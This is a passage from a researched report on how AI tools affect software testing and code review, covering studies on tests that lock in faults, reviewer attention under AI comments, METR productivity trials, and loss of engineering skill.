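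3. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote a test for the lines the pull request had changed. It saw the faulty code and the code from before the pull request, but never the correct version.
4. The model had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code and covered the right lines.
5. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the original, correct code.

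| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing: passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing: passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. This is partly because the fourth step pushes the model to change any test that fails, including one that reveals the fault. Tools of this kind usually discard tests that still fail at the end, so a team would usually not see the fault-revealing ones. Among the tests a team would see, those that passed on the faulty code, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault.

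These percentages apply only to code that has a fault the existing tests miss. If one pull request in ten had such a fault, about 1% to 3% of all passing tests would be fault-enforcing.

The faults were also artificial, and some were easy to recognise. In one SciPy example, the altered code raised an error whenever someone called a function with its default settings, and the generated test expected that error. An attentive reviewer might wonder why normal use should fail, although no participant in the EvoSuite experiment pointed out a similar mistake. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error of some kind.

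Charoosaei and colleagues then put each fault into later versions of the project and reran its fault-enforcing test. They followed most tests through several months of the project's history. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven of the 2,480 tests, all in pandas, ever began to detect their fault. At some point, the projects' own tests caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

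They also let faults build up by adding a new one, with its test, at many of the later pull requests. Some versions had more than 20 faults at once. The other faults almost never changed a test's result. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. The projects' own tests individually caught at least 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults. The researchers call this a deliberately adverse stress test and do not present it as a model of how faults build up in practice.

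The study simulates a developer who accepts every test without checking it. Because it didn't observe any people, it can't show how often developers merge fault-enforcing tests or how long real faults survive. The simulation also leaves out customer complaints, which might bring a real fault to light. *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) gives some evidence that people do accept tests without checking them, since several students felt less responsible for tests that ChatGPT had written and were more inclined to accept them uncritically.

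The results of Kaufman and her co-authors give a rough idea of what a review would change. If reviewers accepted 51% of the fault-enforcing tests and 74% of the other passing tests, the fault-enforcing share would fall from between 11% and 29% to between 8% and 22%. The true share after review could be higher, because fault-enforcing tests match the code's behaviour, and a reviewer can discover the mistake only by checking the specification.

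## Reviewing code with AI comments

AI tools now comment on lines of code in pull requests, as human reviewers do, often before the human reviewer starts. These comments draw the reviewer's attention to particular lines, so they can lead the reviewer to miss defects elsewhere even when every comment is correct.

Suppose a programmer submits the shop's faulty discount code, and an AI tool comments that one variable has an unclear name and one function lacks a description. Both comments are right. The reviewer agrees, waits for the two changes and approves the code. Nobody has looked closely at the condition "greater than 100", so the reviewer has made an omission error.

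### How flagged places narrow a search

Researchers have studied this problem in radiology, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search a marked area first and search the other areas less. This helps them find cancer in the marked area but makes them more likely to miss it elsewhere.

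The paper separates searching for a mass from deciding whether it is cancer. In one experiment, people were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place, although the same laboratory has not found this every time. In the shop example, the reviewer could skim past the discount condition, or read it and decide it must be fine because the tool had not flagged it.

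People may also stop searching too soon. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, link early stopping to cues that are relevant to the task and note that people remember poorly where they have already looked. A reviewer who has worked through eight comments could easily feel they have covered the whole change.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before seeing the computer's marks, but missed more of the correctly marked ones (11% compared with 6%). These results may not fully carry over to code review, because a reviewer has to follow what the code does as well as scan it.

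### The GPT-4 experiment

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect on code review. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience to review small programs in Java or Python, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had put 48 issues into the 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors in logic. They compared 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

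- manual, with no comments to start from
- AI review, with a list of comments from GPT-4 that the developer could keep, edit, delete or add to
- complete review, with a comment on every injected issue

The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase them and told participants that AI had generated them. This simulated a much better tool than any that existed at the time.

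| Average per review | Manual | AI review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues on the list provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed issues the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Total issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

The third row is the total minus the issues kept. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues on GPT-4's list. The figures in the table give 81%, probably because developers discarded more from the longer lists. Both percentages measure how often developers accepted the issues, not whether the issues were real. The researchers did not plant wrong comments, so the experiment does not show how often developers would accept them.

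The extra issues GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the injected issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's extra issues 1.6, although their ratings often differed. One of GPT-4's comments was a request for more explanation of code that was already fairly clear. But GPT-4 missed a serious error in a number-conversion program, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

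Developers found a median of half the injected issues, whether or not they had GPT-4's list. The list contained 42% of the issues on average. If developers with the list had also found half of the issues it left out, they would have found about 71% in total. They apparently found only about one in seven of those missing issues.

This doesn't prove that the list narrowed the developers' search, because the issues that GPT-4 missed may have been hard for people too. If GPT-4 found only issues that the developers would have found anyway, the result would have stayed at 50% even if they had searched as widely as before.

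The places where developers commented are better evidence. In the 24 manual reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 in the 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's list. The average review covered about the same number of lines in both groups, so developers with the list commented on the same lines as one another more often. For one program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three reviewers with the list raised three such issues. A team that assigns two reviewers so that they notice different things would get less from the second one if both started from the list.

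Even so, comments don't show everywhere a developer looked. The study was also too small to rule out an improvement on serious issues, though it found none. Based on the reported standard error, the odds of finding an injected issue with GPT-4's list could plausibly have been anywhere from half to twice the odds without it.

Comments may sometimes lead reviewers to search more widely. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find particular types of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked. For example, a comment about one boundary value might remind a reviewer to check the others.

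Neither list saved time. Reviews took longer on average with a list, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers excluded 13 faulty time measurements. With the complete list, developers spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes in manual reviews.

The developers didn't know that the list was complete, so they sensibly checked its comments and kept searching. After months with such a tool, they might trust it enough to stop searching. That would save time, but they would miss any problems the tool missed.

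### What has changed since GPT-4

AI reviewers have improved a lot. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and people found the other half later. The researchers gave AI agents the original pull requests without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. GPT-4's 42% came from different code and issues, so it is not directly comparable.

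The newer agents were also better at finding severe bugs than minor ones. Compared with the agents, human reviewers did relatively well on maintainability problems and relatively badly on severe bugs. The finding that AI comments add mostly minor issues therefore depends on the model, and probably no longer holds for the best models.

Agents did up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company than on open-source projects, partly because only 23% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. For example, if the rule "100 or more" appears only in a policy document, an agent that reads only the changed code can't detect the error in the discount condition.

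A better list leaves fewer defects for reviewers to miss, but it may not stop them from narrowing their search. In the earlier experiment, developers with the complete list also commented on fewer different lines in total (407) than those without a list. Finding the bugs that agents still miss often requires knowledge of the project, which is where human reviewers can add the most.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. Out of 1,000 bugs, the agent caught 719, and human reviewers, working separately from the agent, had caught another 102 that it missed. If the reviewers had started from the agent's list and searched less elsewhere, they would have missed some of those 102. A team could therefore catch 82.1% if the AI comments did not change how people search.

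False alarms also remain a problem. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty benchmark programs but rejected 14% to 16% of correct ones. At those rates, if 10 out of 100 programs were faulty, the reviewers would correctly reject about 10 and wrongly reject 13 or 14, and someone would have to check every rejection. The study did not measure how long checking takes.

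Reviewers saved no time even with a list that had no errors or gaps, so the quality of the model is not the main reason. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the AI comments, but the pull requests took longer to close on average.

### Meta's trial of AI-written patches

AI output can also slow reviewers down by giving them more to check. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe a tool at Meta that drafts patches to address human reviewers' comments. The patches are meant to save the code's author work, but the first version of the tool also showed them to the reviewer.

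Meta tested the tool in a randomised trial in October and November 2024, comparing patches from GPT-4o with no patches. With the patches, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at the changes. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for both, but its results table gives 6.7% for the time reviewers spent looking.) Engineers' feedback suggested that reviewers felt obliged to check any patch on the page before approving the change.

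The team then ran a second trial with the patches collapsed for reviewers, who could still open them. This time the increases were 0.4% and 1.2%, small enough to be due to chance. Authors applied patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

The trials used random assignment, so they give much stronger evidence about time than the earlier experiment, which had 24 reviews per condition. But they didn't measure defects. Reviewers may have caught some bad patches in the extra minutes they spent in the first trial, and with the patches collapsed, authors have to do more of that checking. A team that makes the same change should find out whether authors do it.

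### Review volume and the 2026 survey

AI also increases the amount of code that needs review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

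Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help review code. They reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than the others did. Developers with too many reviews have more reason to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI review made things worse. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

Of the respondents who answered, 78% still said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. But 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

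These answers are compatible, because a reviewer with twice as many pull requests might read each one less thoroughly than before, yet do better with AI than without it. Most reviewers (71%) also said that they now focused more on matters such as design and the purpose of a change. This works well if the AI catches the detailed errors, but 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

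The survey also suggests that AI comments direct attention in everyday work, since 57% of respondents had used them to understand a pull request or decide where to look. But only about 9% of the developers who received the survey took part, all at one company. They were also judging their own reviews, so they could not report defects that both they and the AI had missed.

### Do engineers become careless over time?

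None of these studies followed the same reviewers as they got used to AI. A simple way would be to compare their reviews before and after their project started using agents. But other things change in the meantime, such as company policy, workload and the tools that everyone uses.

Difference-in-differences is a method for separating the two. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers in projects with agents wrote an average of six comments per pull request before the agents arrived and four afterwards. Over the same period, reviewers in similar projects without agents went from six comments to four and a half. The estimated effect of the agents is the first change minus the second:

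(4 − 6) − (4.5 − 6) = −0.5

The before-and-after comparison shows a drop of two comments, but a drop of one and a half would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted agents.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used this method to look for complacency. The study followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers from projects without agent activity as controls. The data came from AIDev, a collection of over 456,000 pull requests by coding agents introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

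Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after projects adopted agents. The same thing happened in the control projects, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. All three measures of testing discipline improved slightly in the projects with agents, and developers' coding effort stayed about the same. The largest change was in pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer.

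The study is good evidence against the idea that adopting agents quickly makes developers neglect their tests. It is weaker evidence that AI has no effect on how carefully people review. Difference-in-differences removes any change that both groups share, so it would show no effect if AI made reviewers in both groups equally less careful. Developers in the control projects could have used chatbots, or AI tools that leave no trace in the project's history, and they may also have faced the same pressure to review faster.

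The improvements also may not mean that developers put in more effort, because language models can easily write long descriptions and tests.

### What repository data shows about attention

A project's history records when a reviewer approved a change and what they wrote, but not what they read or understood. A reviewer who approves a change after two minutes without comment may have read ten good lines carefully or read nothing. If AI tools correct more errors before the review starts, reviewers can spend less time on each review and approve a larger share of changes while being as careful as before.

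Later bug fixes are better evidence of what reviewers missed. To build their benchmark, Yang and colleagues traced fixes back to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. A team could use the same method to count the bugs that got past its reviewers before and after it adopted AI comments. But this count includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it depends on how many bugs the submitted code contained. If AI-written code had fewer bugs, the count could fall even if reviewers became less careful.

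Eye tracking measures attention more directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software professionals review four Python files, with some of the code labelled as AI-generated. People had written all of it, and other participants saw each labelled passage without the label, so the comparison isolates the label's effect.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. Of the 32 participants, 20 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The extra attention would not have shown up in a project's history or a survey.

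The researchers did not score whether participants found the faults in the code, so the extra time may not have helped. The sessions lasted only about an hour, and participants knew that a device was recording their eyes. People who are wary of AI-written code in a laboratory may still become careless after reviewing it every day for a year.

Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed that a machine had written a patch. This shortcut is sensible if the tests are sound. In the shop example, the reviewer would find a passing test that expects an order of 100 to cost 100.

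## Working speed and engineers' estimates of it

AI comments saved reviewers no time in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, yet most engineers who use AI say it makes them faster. They can easily be wrong, because they don't know how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared engineers' estimates with measured times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from these projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

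The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, sent their work through the project's usual review and reported the time they had spent. The outcome was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

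| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers adjusted for this to get the 19% estimate.

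The developers also reported the measured times themselves, so they had not simply lost track of how long they worked. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6. They misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI. At the measured rate, a task that takes 60 minutes unaided would take about 71 minutes with AI. To believe that AI had saved 20% of the time, a developer would have to think the task would have taken 89 minutes without it.

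### Why AI may have slowed developers down

The developers knew their projects well, so the AI had less to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Developers said the AI handled such large projects poorly and lacked unwritten knowledge about them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Developers also spend time on suggestions they reject. Suppose, for example, that requesting and checking a suggestion takes three minutes, and that a usable one saves five minutes of writing. If 44% are usable, each request saves an average of 2.2 minutes but takes three, so the developer loses time. AI would save time only if more than 60% were usable.

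The researchers labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up its output (9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

Developers' optimism may have contributed, since people who expect AI to help will keep using it on tasks where it doesn't. Some developers also said that work took less effort with AI, which could make it worth using even if it is slower. Becker and colleagues consider these explanations tentative because the trial was too small to separate them.

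Developers may have spent part of the extra time carefully checking the AI's suggestions. The projects had strict review standards, and the researchers saw no clear difference in the quality of the work with and without AI. Developers who accepted more suggestions unread would probably have finished sooner but made more mistakes, so comparing speed alone can be misleading.

The slowdown occurred when experts used early-2025 tools on code they knew well. It does not estimate the effect of today's tools, and even at the time it might not have applied to new projects or unfamiliar code. Because the trial had only 16 developers, a repeat could have given a very different result. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat could have found anything from 55% less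 time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown.

### Company experiments that found gains

*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites three earlier field experiments that Cui and colleagues ran with 4,867 developers at companies. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found a moderate positive effect on productivity (g = 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58).

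If the tasks stayed the same size and developers worked the same hours, 26% more tasks would mean 21% less time per task. METR's result may differ partly because the developers it studied knew their code unusually well.

The experiments also measured different things. METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. In the company experiments, the researchers counted the tasks developers completed. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise such a count without increasing the work done, for example if developers split their work into smaller pieces. If each task became 21% smaller, developers would complete 26% more of them for the same total work. However, there is no evidence that splitting explains the whole gain.

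Lines of code can also overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 (discussed in Kwa, 2026). Coding is only part of their job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa, a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

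For a testing team, the equivalent count would be the number of tests, which overstated the students' gain in the library experiment.

### METR's February 2026 update

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results in February 2026:

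| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person 20 hours.

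Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour unaided. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the experiment will find no saving.

The developers who took part were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short, which would also hide some of the time AI saved. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

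Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the finished work differed in quality or in how many tests they had written, which makes task times hard to compare.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the true time saving is probably larger than these estimates. This seems likely, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much larger. Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't settle the question either, because most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average.

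### Comparing a newer model with an older one

People who won't work without AI may still agree to use an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which further trains an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

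A fixed task prevents people from choosing work that suits the AI or splitting it into smaller pieces. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves. Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast as they were alone if Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 saved no time.

The task was also unusually easy to score, since anyone can time a program. A tester who asks AI for an expected result has no such measurement for checking the answer. We can't tell from the speedup whether participants understood the changes, would have noticed a wrong one or could have continued without the model. The speedup also covers only active human work time, which may differ from the total time needed to finish a job.

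There is less evidence of such a gain in everyday work. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

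That share is a poor measure of speed because it was already about 93% before the release, and in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves. The number of pull requests is a better measure. Developers opened an average of 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so losing Fable 5 did not noticeably slow them down.

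Hua also studied six upgrades to other Claude models. In the week after an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't, relative to the week before (95% confidence interval −4.9% to +10.2%). The interval is consistent with a modest gain, but not with one close to 80%.

The results don't contradict METR's pilot. Most former Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which is newer than the model in the pilot, and after the suspension only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5. They may also have used the better model for harder tasks, or finished earlier and done something else. Still, a team shouldn't expect a speedup on one well-defined task to raise its total output by the same factor.

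### Why self-reported speed is weak evidence

Engineers' estimates of their gains from AI have grown. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller change in the value of their work, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

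When people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, the gain in speed can be larger than the gain in value. Suppose a tester uses AI to write 40 tests in an hour, and writing them by hand would have taken an eight-hour day. The tester could truthfully report working eight times as fast. But if the team would have written only the five most important tests without AI, the other 35 may add little.

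The same respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and it found that AI slowed its developers down. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time. However, the developers in the trial also believed that AI was helping them.

METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

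People can honestly misjudge how much time AI saves them. They can remember how long a task took with AI, but have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. They may remember the program that appeared in a minute better than the half hour they spent correcting it. They may also confuse less effort with less time. An engineer who uses AI for everything has no recent unaided work to compare with, so estimates could become less accurate as reliance grows.

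The gap of about 40 percentage points between estimated and measured time savings in METR's first trial can't be used to correct other surveys. It came from 16 people using older tools, and METR knows of no other study that compared estimates with measurements for the same people on the same outcome. Self-reports are better evidence of what people can observe directly, such as whether they find the work tiring, than of working speed.

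### How the work itself changes

Software logs can record changes in behaviour that people don't notice. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from JetBrains programming tools from October 2022 to October 2024. The study compared 400 developers who used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 onwards with 400 who never used it.

| Average change per month | AI users | Non-users |
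|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Returns to the programming window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |

AI users typed more and more, but they also deleted more and switched windows more often. For every 100 extra characters they typed, they made about 17 extra deletions, compared with about 10 for non-users. This is consistent with them reworking AI-generated code, but the logs don't record who or what wrote the deleted code.

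The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI. About 82% said AI had made them more productive. Half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code, and 53% had noticed no change in how often they switched context. These were different people from those in the logs, so the study doesn't show that anyone misjudged their own behaviour. It also doesn't show that AI caused the trends, because people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, and some of the "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or another company's assistant. Developers who type more also don't necessarily get more done.

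Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked the same professional engineers about their work twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. All of them used AI, and 95 answered both questionnaires. Each time, 84% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity.

Participants rated how much time they spent on six kinds of work with AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and restructuring code as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. The average verification score was 0.26 points above the creation score in the first questionnaire and 0.53 points above it in the second. The increase in this difference was statistically significant, although neither score changed significantly on its own.

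The average for testing rose from 2.52 to 2.77 but stayed below the midpoint of 3, so on balance engineers felt they spent less time on testing than they would without AI. Some may not have counted checking AI output as testing. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes, work that doesn't fit well into the usual categories.

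Over the same six months, participants rated AI's effect on three aspects of their work: how quickly they got feedback, how much mental effort the work took and how well they could concentrate without interruption. The share who said AI had made at least one of these worse rose from 14% to 27%. The average rating for feedback improved significantly. The averages for mental effort and concentration fell, but the declines could be due to chance, and both stayed positive. One engineer wrote of using AI, "This does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process."

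Engineers can evidently feel productive while parts of the work become less pleasant, so a survey only about productivity would miss the change. The cause is less clear because there was no comparison group and 82% of the participants changed their combination of AI tools between the questionnaires. They may have been reacting to new tools rather than to longer use. The largest change they reported was in writing code. By April 2025, 82% of respondents said they spent less time on it with AI, so they also practiced it less.

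## Loss of skill

Engineers who let AI write code and tests get less practice, but they don't necessarily become less skilled. To find out, someone has to test them with the AI switched off. There are three possible reasons for a poor result:

- They once had the skill and lost it because they stopped using it.
- They never acquired the skill, because AI did the task from the start.
- They still have the skill but make less effort when the AI is absent.

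Researchers use the word "deskilling" for forgetting a skill, never learning it, and making less effort, although people who only make less effort have lost no ability. A manager needs to know which has happened, because people who have forgotten a skill need practice, people who never learned it need teaching, and people who make less effort may need neither.

### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose a tester working without AI checks the shop's discount with orders of 50 and 150 and misses the fault at 100. That result fits all three explanations, so researchers need to know more:

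| Explanation | Earlier scores without AI | How the problem develops | What improves the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded skill | Good | Slowly, over months or years | Practice, usually less than it took to learn the skill |
| Skill never acquired | Poor or none | Scores rise less than those of people who learn without AI | Learning the skill from the beginning |
| Less effort | Good | Within minutes or days | A good reason to try, such as a reward |

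If the tester tries an order of 100 as soon as someone offers a bonus for each defect, they had not lost the skill. But a bonus may also lead people to make up for a partly forgotten skill by working longer, so researchers should keep the time fixed. They also need a comparison group that keeps working without AI, since scores can change for other reasons.

### Learning a new library with AI

In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin on whether AI prevents people from learning a skill. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python every week for over a year. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once.

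After a short warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to program two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz beforehand, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

Participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, although Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the participants with AI had learned less rather than forgotten what they knew.

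The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had made more errors during the task, and Anthropic suggests that they learned to debug by fixing them. The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes compared with 25, and the difference could be due to chance. Several participants in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

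The researchers also used screen recordings to sort people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
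| Began with a few questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as participants without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may therefore protect learning. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the highest-scoring one had only two people.

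The trial covered one short task, with a quiz minutes later, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would have caught up the next time they used Trio. Anthropic was also studying a kind of product it sells, though that gave it no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm. According to DevClass (2026), the research came from an Anthropic fellowship programme on AI safety, and part of the concern was that people with weaker skills will find it harder to supervise capable AI systems.

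*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* offers some evidence that such a gap can last at least two days. In this 2026 experiment, 29 programming students worked with AI and 26 without. The students with AI scored higher on the coding tasks (89% compared with 69%) but remembered less immediately afterwards (41% compared with 53%). After 48 hours the memory scores were almost unchanged, at 39% and 52%. The students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may be why they remembered more. Time is a less likely explanation in Anthropic's trial, where both groups took about equally long.

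Longer-term evidence comes from schools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The cause is less certain in this study because the students chose whether to use AI.

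People can improve at a task while using AI, but by less than they would have without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked on logic puzzles in three phases, and some could pay for AI help in the second. From the first phase to the last, the average rate at which they earned rewards rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between no help and cheap help was only weak evidence of an effect (one-sided p < 0.10).

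### Experienced doctors working without their usual AI

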